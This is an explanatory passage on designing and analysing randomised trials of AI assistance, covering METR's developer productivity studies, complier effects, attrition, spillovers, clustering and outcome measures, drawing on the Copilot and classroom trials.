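METR's first trial extended the crossover idea from two tasks per person to many. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code is public) and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The projects also had strict standards for accepting changes.

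1. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss then assigned the task to one of two conditions. In the "AI-allowed" condition, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. In the "AI-disallowed" condition, they could use no generative AI, although they could still use search engines, which sometimes contain some.
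4. The developer did the tasks in any order, usually while recording the screen. Another developer typically reviewed the work, and the participant made any changes the reviewer asked for and reported the total time.

When developers used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The list of tasks was fixed before random assignment, so using AI could not change which tasks were counted. A trial that counts lines of code or finished pieces of work can show a gain just because AI users write longer code or divide their work more finely.

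The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. In the raw averages, the AI-allowed tasks took 34 per cent longer. But those tasks were also slightly harder by chance, judging by the forecasts of how long they would take without AI. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in essence is:

log(time) = a + b × log(forecast time without AI) + c × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + noise

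Allowing AI multiplies the expected time by e^c, whatever the difficulty of the task. The estimate of e^c was 1.19, so tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. METR (2026) later gave a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent for this increase, alongside newer results. The same kind of chance imbalance halved the estimate in the six-person example, where the experimenter had no earlier measurement to correct it with.

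Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. At the end of the study, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but the trial's estimate was a 19 per cent increase. The outside experts whom Becker and colleagues asked were further off. The 34 economists predicted an average reduction of 39 per cent, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 per cent.

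The trial is much stronger evidence against the developers' belief than it is for a slowdown. A 20 per cent reduction is far outside the interval, whereas a slowdown of 2 per cent, which hardly matters, is just inside it. The 246 tasks also came from only 16 people. Having many tasks per person makes the estimate more precise for those people, but it gives much less information about how another 16 would do.

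### Testing other explanations

The developers could always decline to use AI, so having the option should not have slowed down anyone who knew when using it would take longer. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed and that six did not. For the other ten, the evidence was mixed, unclear or absent.

Several of the 21 factors were possible faults in the experiment. Developers might have secretly used AI on the AI-disallowed tasks, which would have made the two conditions more alike, but Becker and colleagues found only three such cases in 54 screen recordings. The developers had not ignored the tools either, as they used AI in 83.6 per cent of the AI-allowed tasks with labelled recordings. Only 44 per cent had used the Cursor editor before, so unfamiliarity might have slowed them down. But those who used similar editors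 in both conditions still took 24 per cent longer with AI, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Other ways of measuring time and estimating the effect gave similar results.

The slowdown had five likely causes. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that they learned little from it. The projects were large and complicated, and they depended on unwritten knowledge that the models lacked. The models were also unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. In 74 recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled in detail, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. They were also idle slightly more often.

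Some of the unclear factors could change what the result means. Developers wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, which might mean that they did more than the task required. But those who said that their tasks had grown slowed down less than the others. Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it was less tiring. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial is too small for firm comparisons between subgroups, so their list of causes is suggestive at best, and less convincing than the checks that used the whole data set.

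One participant, the sole active maintainer of a web-browser engine written in JavaScript, later published an account of the trial. The maintainer did 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine with AI allowed and ten without. One AI-allowed task, finding out why some tests ran slowly, was forecast to take 30 minutes but took more than four hours. Another, writing a large number of tests, was forecast to take one hour and also took more than four. The maintainer wondered whether this was bad luck, but noticed that forecasts had been wrong in both directions, with and without AI allowed, and decided to trust the average.

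The models were bad at matching the project's style. After the maintainer had rewritten the prompt extensively, the models would write three or four good tests in a row and then make some bizarre mistake. One kept using a constant that did not exist in the official web specification. Yet the maintainer found some dull tasks more engaging with AI, because getting it to do all the work became a sort of game. On the AI-disallowed tasks, the maintainer simply wrote code, and the screen recording helped prevent distraction.

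### Why people misjudge their own speed

The maintainer's game is one possible reason slower work felt faster, but the trial wasn't designed to explain this. Nate Rush, who co-led the study, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the work did not fully address the question.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they later reported, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which also depends on how long the same task would have taken without AI, a potential outcome they never saw.

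Self-reported speedups have risen a great deal since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median answers to questions about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers could be right, because AI might let a researcher spend an hour on an interactive chart that would otherwise take two days but is barely worth having. METR thinks that value is closer to what matters for the pace of research.

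Some evidence suggests that even the lower figures are too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other subgroup, though they may also do different work or be overcorrecting. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

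Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have made a larger claim. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an account of a METR report of November 2026, those using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The gap is a good reason not to treat a self-reported multiplier as the speed of the whole organisation. It doesn't show that the staff were wrong by a factor of six, because a company's progress also depends on things like computing power, and faster work on one part of a project may leave people waiting for another.

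### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Ten of the 57 developers came from the first trial, and the new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The developers supplied more than 800 tasks, and METR again tossed a coin for each. By February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues had concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the trial's data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

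| Trial and developers | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, 16 developers | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, and the returning developers' figures look like a reversal within that year. But both new intervals include zero, and the comparison between the two trials is not randomised. The pay, the tasks and the group of people willing to take part changed between the trials, as well as the tools.

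METR's main worry is about which developers and tasks reached the point of randomisation. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One from the first trial was torn between helping with the research and keeping the tools. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The lower pay probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

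Withholding tasks changes which tasks the average describes, but it does not bias the comparison among the tasks that remain, since chance still decides which of them get AI. Other problems arose after assignment and affected that comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the average time for AI-disallowed tasks comes out too low, and AI looks less useful than it is.

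The time measurements had also become ambiguous. By late 2025, many developers were using agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for an hour while it ran, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. The task took 20 minutes of the developer's attention but 80 minutes from start to finish, and the developer could honestly report either figure. This ambiguity was rare in the first trial because people mostly supervised the AI on one task at a time.

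### How withheld tasks bias the average

Suppose AI shortens half of a developer's tasks by 10 per cent and the other half by 60 per cent. The average reduction is 35 per cent. If the developer withholds half of the second kind, two thirds of the submitted tasks are of the first kind and one third are of the second. The trial then estimates:

(2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 60) = 26.7 per cent

The bias can grow as AI improves. Suppose a better model raises the second figure from 60 to 80 per cent, and developers now withhold nine tenths of those tasks. The true average rises from 35 to 45 per cent. But for every ten tasks of the first kind, the trial now includes only one of the second, so its estimate is (10 × 10 + 80)/11, or 16.4 per cent. Someone who compared the two trials would wrongly conclude that the better model helped less.

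For this reason, METR considers its figures probably a lower bound on the speed-up. It adds that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The lower-bound argument also assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, because its developers expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. If developers are wrong about where AI helps, the tasks they withhold may be much like the rest, and leaving them out would bias the estimate little.

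A rough independent reanalysis of the data METR released estimated that AI shortened tasks by 12 per cent where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5 per cent elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because the analyst tried several ways of dividing the tasks and favoured one that gave a large difference. Still, it suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps, and therefore that METR is right about the direction of the bias. The reanalysis can't show the size of the bias, because nobody timed the tasks that developers held back.

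### Designs that people will agree to

One of several replacements METR has proposed is to run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly at higher pay. Most people will work without AI for a day if the pay is good, so fewer should refuse or drop out. But a one-day trial can't include tasks that take 20 hours without AI, which may be where AI helps most. Trials long enough to include them would be expensive. The first trial involved roughly 490 hours of work, which at $150 an hour comes to about $74,000, and METR expects costs to rise as the gap between working with and without AI widens.

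Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have less reason to pick tasks with the coin toss in mind, though they should still list the tasks before learning their assignment. METR points out that recruitment would be harder, because volunteers would risk losing AI altogether, and that the trial would detect effects less reliably, because differences between developers would no longer cancel out. A large advantage for studying agents is that, if a developer runs five at once, researchers can measure that person's output over a month instead of trying to divide each hour among five tasks. A company deciding whether to buy the tools probably cares more about the month's output, and company field experiments on coding assistants often assign access by person.

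METR has also looked for evidence that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In an analysis in METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent, to try to put an upper bound on the productivity gain. Transcripts cover ordinary work and are easy to collect, but they contain no control group, so the analyst has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

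The remaining option is to give everyone the same task. Participants then can't withhold the tasks that suit AI best, but the result depends heavily on which task the researchers pick. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Peng and others in which an AI assistant made developers 56 per cent faster at writing a very basic web server. Such programs are probably common in the models' training data, and the developers didn't have the advantage of years of experience with the code. Developers on a mature project have that experience, and the first METR trial suggests that it matters.

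METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, reports a pilot of this design that changed the control condition by giving the control group an older AI model. The pilot randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone tried to speed up the same program, which fine-tuned a model (gave an existing model further training). Each participant had eight hours of active working time, excluding time spent waiting for an agent. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

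Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers gave for refusing. The result is preliminary, since METR publishes its notes with less review than its full papers. The task, speeding up a program, may also suit AI unusually well because every attempt gets a clear score. The pilot is also narrower than the earlier trials, because it estimates only the gain from upgrading.

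## Contamination, spillovers, unused access and dropout

Random assignment determines who gets access to AI, but not who uses it. Some people in the AI group never open the tool (unused access). Some people in the control group use AI anyway (contamination), and others pick up tips from people who have it (spillover). Some people leave before researchers measure their work (dropout), much as METR's developers left some of their AI-disallowed tasks unfinished. All of these can distort the comparison between the groups.

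### Why people stay in the group they were assigned to

An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to AI with everyone assigned to the control condition, whether or not they followed their instructions. Someone who never opened the chatbot still counts as part of the AI group. A per-protocol analysis keeps only the people who followed their instructions. Those people may differ from the others, so this can bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed.

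Suppose 50 per cent of the AI group complete a task, against 44 per cent of the controls. AI is used by 80 per cent of the AI group and 20 per cent of the controls. Three kinds of people could produce these figures:

| Kind of person | Share of each group | Success in AI group | Success in control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses AI in either group | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Uses AI only if assigned to it | 60% | 50% | 40% |
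| Uses AI in neither group | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 44% |

A per-protocol analysis drops the third kind from the AI group and the first kind from the controls. The remaining AI group succeeds (60 × 50 + 20 × 70)/80 = 55 per cent of the time, and the remaining controls (60 × 40 + 20 × 30)/80 = 37.5 per cent. The difference is 17.5 points, although AI adds only 10 points for the people whose use depends on their assignment. The estimate is too high because the keenest AI users in this example are also the best at the task, and the analysis removes them only from the controls.

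If the keenest users are instead the worst at the task, and the 70s and 30s in the table swap, the overall rates are still 50 and 44 per cent. But the per-protocol rates become 45 and 47.5 per cent, which makes AI appear harmful.

### The effect on people who comply

People who use AI only if assigned to it are called compliers. The other two kinds behave the same way in both groups, so they add nothing to the 6-point difference. Compliers must account for all of it. Their share of each group is the difference in uptake, because AI users in the AI group are of the first two kinds (80 per cent) and AI users among the controls are only of the first (20 per cent). So:

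complier average effect = (difference in outcome)/(difference in uptake) = (50 − 44)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 10 points

This calculation gives the right answer without removing anyone or identifying the compliers. It can't make a weak result stronger, because dividing by 0.6 enlarges the standard error as well as the effect. Dilution also means a trial needs about (10/6)², or 2.8, times as many people to detect the 6-point difference as reliably as a 10-point one.

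Kelly and colleagues recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis, with the complier effect as a check. That suits an employer who wants to know what will happen if staff get a tool they are free to ignore. For a trial of dangerous misuse, the complier effect deserves at least equal weight, because someone planning an attack with a model's help will presumably use the model. In an intention-to-treat analysis, unused access and contamination both make the model look safer than it is.

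The formula needs two assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that assignment affects the outcome only through use of the AI. Suppose the AI group also gets a tutorial that adds 3 points to everyone's success rate, including people who never open the chatbot. Half of the 6-point difference then comes from the tutorial, so the true complier effect is 5 points, but the formula gives 10. The same kind of error occurs if people in the control group lose motivation because they weren't given the AI.

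The second assumption is that nobody does the opposite of their assignment. An employee might avoid the company's assistant because the employer logs every query, yet use a personal chatbot if assigned to the control group. Suppose 5 per cent of people behave like this and would gain 40 points from AI, while 65 per cent are compliers who gain 10. The difference in uptake is still 60 percentage points, but the difference in outcome falls to 6.5 − 2 = 4.5 points, and the formula gives an effect of 7.5 points instead of 10. Such people are probably rare. AI trials seem much more likely to break the first assumption, since they often combine access with training or encouragement.

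### Coding assistants at three companies

Low uptake had a large effect on the best-known field experiments on AI and programming. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. At the time (2022 and 2023), Copilot was an autocompletion tool that suggested code as the developer typed, so the results provide little evidence about today's coding agents. The companies ran the trials to inform their own decisions, and two of the researchers work at Microsoft, which owns Copilot. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) each developer completed per week.

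| Company | Developers analysed | Effect of using Copilot on completed tasks | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 316 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26.1% | 10.3 |

These are complier effects, and the combined figure has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 6 to 46 per cent. The sample provides less information than its size suggests. The manufacturer supplied 62 per cent of the developers, but it gave them all access within about six weeks and randomised only the order, so the groups differed for only a short time. Its result gets about 6 per cent of the weight in the combined estimate, compared with about 64 per cent for Microsoft's.

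At Microsoft, an email told the AI group that they could sign up for Copilot, but only 8.5 per cent did so in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023, five months into the trial, raised that to 42.5 per cent. By April so many controls were asking for Copilot that the company ended the trial early and gave them access. The two groups' use of Copilot therefore differed substantially for only a couple of months.

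Over the whole period before controls got access, Microsoft developers who were offered Copilot completed 3.9 per cent more tasks than controls, with a standard error of 3.8. The complier effect is 22.2 per cent, with a standard error of 22.0. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Their ratio implies an average gap in uptake of about 18 percentage points. Pooling Microsoft and Accenture gives a similar intention-to-treat effect of 4.7 per cent, with a standard error of 3.6.

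To reach the headline figure from there, Cui and colleagues added the manufacturer and later months, and gave more weight to periods when the gap in uptake was large. This is sensible because a week in which hardly anyone uses Copilot provides little information about its effect. But without the weighting, the combined estimate is 18.7 per cent with a standard error of 15.1, so the evidence that Copilot helped at all depends heavily on the weighting. If Copilot improved during the trials, the weighting also changes which version the estimate mostly describes.

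Accenture's developers got a training session as well as the email, and their managers encouraged them to use the tool. Uptake passed 60 per cent within a couple of months. The encouragement made the trial more informative but made the first assumption less likely to hold, because a developer whose manager takes an interest may finish more work with or without Copilot.

Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect from changes in developers' output after they adopted it, without relying on random assignment alone. This gave 7.6 per cent at Microsoft, far below the randomised estimate, and 52.7 per cent at Accenture, far above it. The randomised estimates are imprecise enough that both gaps could be due to chance. But such gaps would also be expected if keen adopters differ from other developers in different ways at different firms, and nobody could have known beforehand whether to adjust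 the estimates up or down.

### Copilot for office work

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds AI to email, documents and video meetings. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers its first year with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, about half of whom got a licence. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. Over 90 per cent of the workers assigned a licence used Copilot at least once in six months, but on average they used it in only 41 per cent of weeks. The average ranged from 6.3 per cent of weeks at one firm to 75 per cent at another, although all the firms had volunteered to be early adopters.

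Assigning workers a Copilot licence reduced their time on email by 1.3 hours a week. Dillon and colleagues estimate that the saving was 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent, for those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks because they had been assigned a licence. The ratio of the two figures implies that assignment raised the share of workers using Copilot that often by about 36 percentage points.

The larger figure depends on how they defined "use". Someone who used Copilot in 40 per cent of weeks counts as a non-user, so if that person saved an hour on email, the formula attributes the hour to the regular users. This breaks the assumption that assignment has an effect only through use as defined. Counting anyone who ever opened Copilot as a user would give about 1.3/0.9, or 1.4 hours, but that is an average across regular users and people who barely tried it. If occasional users saved some time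 but less than regular users did, the true saving for regular users lies between 1.4 and 3.6 hours.

Other versions of the paper show how much the definition matters. In one, with 6,000 workers, Dillon and colleagues reported a saving of 3 hours for users and 1.4 hours for everyone assigned a licence. In another, they reported a saving of 2 hours for the 80 per cent of the AI group who used the tool in the second half of the trial. The effect of assignment hardly changed between the first two versions, but the figure for users has ranged from 2 to 3.6 hours across versions.

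Some workers in the control group also obtained Copilot licences, and workers in either group could use ChatGPT. Microsoft's logs recorded Copilot use but not the use of other AI tools. The estimates therefore measure what Copilot added to any AI tools workers were already using, and they come from an early version of Copilot, which has since changed a good deal.

### When people leave

Dropout (attrition) that is unrelated to both the treatment and the outcome shrinks the sample but does little other harm. Dropout causes bias when people leave one group for reasons connected with how well they would have done.

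When weaker controls drop out of a trial, the benefit of AI looks smaller than it is, because the remaining controls are stronger on average. Suppose half of 100 controls have a 60 per cent chance of success and the other half have a 20 per cent chance, so that they average 40 per cent. If AI adds 10 percentage points for everyone, a similar group with AI averages 50 per cent. If 20 of the weaker controls leave, the remaining 80 average (50 × 60 + 30 × 20)/80 = 45 per cent, and the apparent effect of AI falls from 10 points to 5. Kelly and colleagues use a similar example, in which the controls who struggle most drop out, but wrongly say that this inflates the effect.

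Researchers can check how much the missing people might matter by assuming extreme outcomes for them. If all 20 missing controls would have failed, the control group's success rate is 36 per cent and AI raises it by 14 points. If all would have succeeded, the rate is 56 per cent and AI lowers it by 6 points. This range includes the true effect of 10 points, but it also includes zero, even though only a fifth of one group is missing. Recording quitters as failures is reasonable when quitting a task means failing it, but not when people leave because they were bored or found a better-paid study.

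Accenture abandoned an earlier trial of Copilot in 2023 after laying off 42 per cent of the participants. Cui and colleagues found that the layoffs affected the two groups equally, and access to Copilot probably did not affect who was laid off. A worse problem was that Microsoft had stopped logging some of the controls' use of Copilot. Assuming these controls had not used Copilot until logging resumed, Cui and colleagues estimated that it reduced completed tasks by 39 per cent, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate of the increase in completed tasks from 26.1 to 21.3 per cent.

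Some exclusions after assignment are safe. Microsoft's original list of 1,746 people included 208 who were not software developers, and excluding them does no harm if their jobs were settled before the trial began. In Accenture's second trial, 49 of the original 369 people had no recorded output, and Cui and colleagues dropped them without saying how many came from each group. Dropping them makes no difference if they never wrote code, but it could bias the result if Copilot influenced who recorded any work.

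### When participants affect one another

The calculations so far also assume that participants do not affect one another's outcomes (no interference), which is often untrue in workplaces and classrooms. If an employee with AI shares AI-written templates with colleagues in the control group, the controls improve and the measured effect shrinks. Interference can also inflate the effect. If developers with AI submit so much code that reviewers fall behind, the controls' work waits longer for approval. Part of the measured effect then comes from slowing the controls, so the trial overstates what the company would gain by giving AI to all its developers.

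The complier formula doesn't correct for spillovers. Someone in the control group who copies a colleague's AI-written template has not used AI, so the uptake figures don't include this indirect exposure.

In Dillon and colleagues' trial, the median worker had one close colleague with a licence, which probably kept spillovers small but limited what the trial could test about whole teams using Copilot. Workers used Copilot most in video meetings, where it can summarise the discussion, yet they spent no less time in meetings. A whole team with meeting summarisers could perhaps cancel a meeting, which one person can't easily do. Dillon and colleagues found few differences for workers who had more colleagues with access, but having a few more licences nearby is very different from redesigning a team's work.

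Cluster randomisation deals with interference within groups by assigning whole teams, classes or clinics to one condition. It reduces precision because members of a group resemble one another. Pupils in a class share a teacher, for example, so the thirtieth pupil adds less information than the first.

Let each pupil's score have variance σ², and let ρ now be the share of that variance that lies between classes rather than within them. For a class of m pupils:

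variance of the class mean = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term in the square brackets comes from the pupils' separate variances, and the second from the m(m − 1) pairings of pupils, whose scores are correlated. If the scores were uncorrelated, the variance would be σ²/m. Clustering multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect. For classes of 30 with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so a trial with 600 such pupils provides about as much information as one that assigns 154 pupils (600/3.9) individually. An analyst who ignores the clustering will report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

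When whole classes are randomised, making each class bigger adds little information. At an intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.1, a class of 30 provides as much information as 7.7 independent pupils, a class of 60 as much as 8.7, and a class of any size no more than 10. Recruiting twice as many classes doubles the information. Randomising small teams loses much less information. Microsoft randomised 616 of its developers individually and 1,130 in teams averaging 6.2 people, and at the same ρ those teams would have a design effect of only about 1.5.

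Even when whole teams are assigned together, tips can pass between teams, and a control team can start using AI on its own. Researchers can measure spillovers by randomising the share of each team that gets the tool, then comparing people without it in teams with many users to people in teams with none.

### Keeping controls away from AI

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a bigger problem in AI trials than in drug trials, because patients in a control group usually can't get an experimental drug, while controls with internet access can open a chatbot in seconds. Researchers can supply restricted laptops and block AI sites on the network. This works best in a supervised room over a few hours, though even there participants have phones. In one laboratory trial of AI help with biology, four of 76 controls said they had used AI although the researchers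 had blocked it on the devices provided.

Usage logs are good for checking whether the AI group used the tool, but much less useful for checking whether the control group used a different one. Screen recordings capture more, but miss anything done on another screen. The interviewees also suggested scheduling the two groups at different times and recruiting people who don't know one another, which reduces spillovers but is hard to arrange within a single company.

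Paying participants for good results makes them try harder, as they would in a real job, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. Paying participants separately for keeping to their assigned condition should reduce cheating, as should promising the control group access to the AI after the trial. Several interviewees preferred getting the incentives right to relying only on detecting cheating.

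With an amnesty question, researchers ask participants after the trial whether they broke the rules, and promise no penalty for admitting it. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed using the answers, like the logs, to exclude rule-breakers. Excluding them from the main analysis is a mistake, because it turns the trial into a per-protocol comparison. The answers are more useful for estimating uptake among the controls, with everyone kept in their assigned group.

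Participants' own reports probably understate AI use in the control group, since some people will not admit to it. If only 5 per cent of controls in the first example admitted using AI, when 20 per cent had, the complier effect would come out as 6/(0.8 − 0.05), or 8 points instead of 10. Researchers can repeat the calculation with higher rates to see how much hidden use would change the conclusion. Paskov and colleagues collected these suggested defences but did not measure how well any of them works.

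## Choosing and grading outcomes

A trial in which everyone keeps to their assigned group and nobody drops out can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Researchers often can't observe the result they care about, so they use a proxy, an easier measure that usually goes with it. In trials of AI assistance, the choice of measure can decide whether the effect looks positive or negative. The usual measures fall into four levels:

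| Outcome | In a clinic | In a school | In a software firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the immediate product | Notes and treatment plans | Practice answers | Code that runs |
| Speed | Minutes per patient | Minutes per assignment | Hours per task |
| Later performance without AI | Diagnosis when the system is down | Exam marks | Finding a bug unaided |
| Final result | Patients who recover | What pupils can do years later | Software that keeps working |

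Researchers can measure what participants produce and how fast they work on the day of the trial. To measure unaided performance, they need another test without the AI, and the final outcomes may take years to appear.

Speed is easy to measure objectively, but finishing faster means little if the work is worse. METR's first trial partly addressed this by including the time developers spent on changes that reviewers requested. Asking people how much faster they were can't replace timing them, because developers in that trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

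### How AI can break a proxy

Homework scores are normally a fair proxy for what a pupil knows, because a pupil who doesn't understand the mathematics usually gets the answers wrong. With a chatbot, the same pupil can get them right. The AI therefore raises the score and makes it a worse measure of knowledge. Researchers couldn't detect this problem using data from before chatbots, even if years of it showed that good homework predicts good exam results.

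*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured pupils' performance both in practice and in a later exam. The trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classrooms. Over four 90-minute sessions, pupils practised mathematics problems in one of three conditions. The control group had textbooks and notes. Another group also had GPT Base, an interface to GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but used guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took the exam without any help.

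| Compared with the control group | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely removed |

If the trial had stopped after the practice sessions, both chatbots would have looked successful. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the paper, Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch" and so did worse on their own. Even GPT Tutor, which more than doubled practice scores, did not produce a comparable gain in the exam.

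The trial can't show which safeguard mattered, because GPT Tutor combined teachers' guidance with withheld answers. A later experiment by Cao and others gives some reason to doubt that withholding answers is enough. Among 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who were first given encouragement and hints.

### Programmers learning a new library

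Adults learning at work face a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied software engineers learning Trio, a library (package of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that handle several jobs at once. According to Anthropic, where both researchers work, the 52 participants were mostly junior. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, and none knew Trio.

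After a warm-up, participants had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both. The others had documentation and web search. The researchers told everyone to work as quickly as possible and to expect a quiz afterwards.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the control group 67 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing queries to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, according to Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers, which is a problem for the usual plan of having people check AI-written code.

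The gap between the two groups of engineers was 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score. People often describe it as 17 per cent, the same figure as in the Turkish trial, but the Turkish figure is a percentage of the control group's marks. The engineers' result is also imprecise. With 26 people per group, the published effect size implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 30 percentage points.

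Participants who delegated the coding to the AI had the lowest scores, but they chose to delegate and may have been the people who found Trio hardest. The instruction to hurry may also have encouraged delegation, and an engineer with a week to learn a library might use the same assistant differently. Because the quiz came straight after the task, the trial measured how much people learned in one session. It can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio.

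### Fifty-two studies of learning

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the wider evidence on AI in schooling up to age 18 in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026). They counted 52 papers with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in their March review. Most were randomised trials, and the rest used other comparison groups. They drew on a repository of 1,686 papers, so strong causal studies are still a small part of the published research.

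The March review found that some AI tools raised students' performance while students had access to them, with mixed effects afterwards. The newer studies suggest that students who have the AI produce their work tend to do worse later without it. Results are better, though still mixed, when students use it to explain material, guide practice or comment on their writing.

An experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 American undergraduates supports this distinction. Students who studied an unfamiliar technical topic with AI scored higher than the control group on a test without AI, both immediately and a week later. Those who had mainly used AI to draft their essays wrote better essays with it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote one alone. But the students chose how to use the AI, so this second comparison has the same weakness as the one between engineers who delegated and those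 who did not. Randomly assigning people to different ways of using the same model would be a better test.

Several trials in the review found gains on outcomes directly tied to the AI's output, but smaller or no gains on less direct ones. Teaching assistants with AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback, and students' revised work scored higher, but the students did no better on a later test. When teachers received AI summaries of their classes' assignments, more pupils started and finished the work, but average scores did not rise. Students also often enjoyed learning with AI without learning more, so their approval is also a poor proxy for learning.

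Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether learning gains last in the long term. In the studies they cite for retention, the follow-up test came between three days and a week later. Most of the new research took place in colleges, and only five of the new studies of tools for students were in American schools. Many papers had not been peer reviewed. The evidence is good enough to reject practice scores as a measure of learning, but a school still can't use it to tell which product will help its pupils.

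### Grading without knowing who had AI

A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam, but essays, diagnoses and treatment plans need human graders, who may mark work generously or harshly if they know it came from the AI group. To blind the graders, researchers can remove names and any mention of AI, then present both groups' work in random order. They can check the blinding afterwards by asking graders to guess which group each piece came from. If each group supplied half the pieces, about half the guesses should be right, and a rate of 80 per cent would mean that the blinding had failed.

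Even graders who don't suspect that AI was used may reward good prose. Kelly and colleagues warn that AI can raise scores through "superficial fluency or verbosity" without improving the ability a trial is meant to measure. Suppose AI adds nothing to the content of people's reports but makes them read more smoothly, and graders unconsciously give six extra points for that. The trial will show an uplift of six points, and a larger sample will make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Length can have the same effect. If a marking scheme gives credit for each relevant illness mentioned, an answer that lists a dozen will score higher than one that names only the right one.

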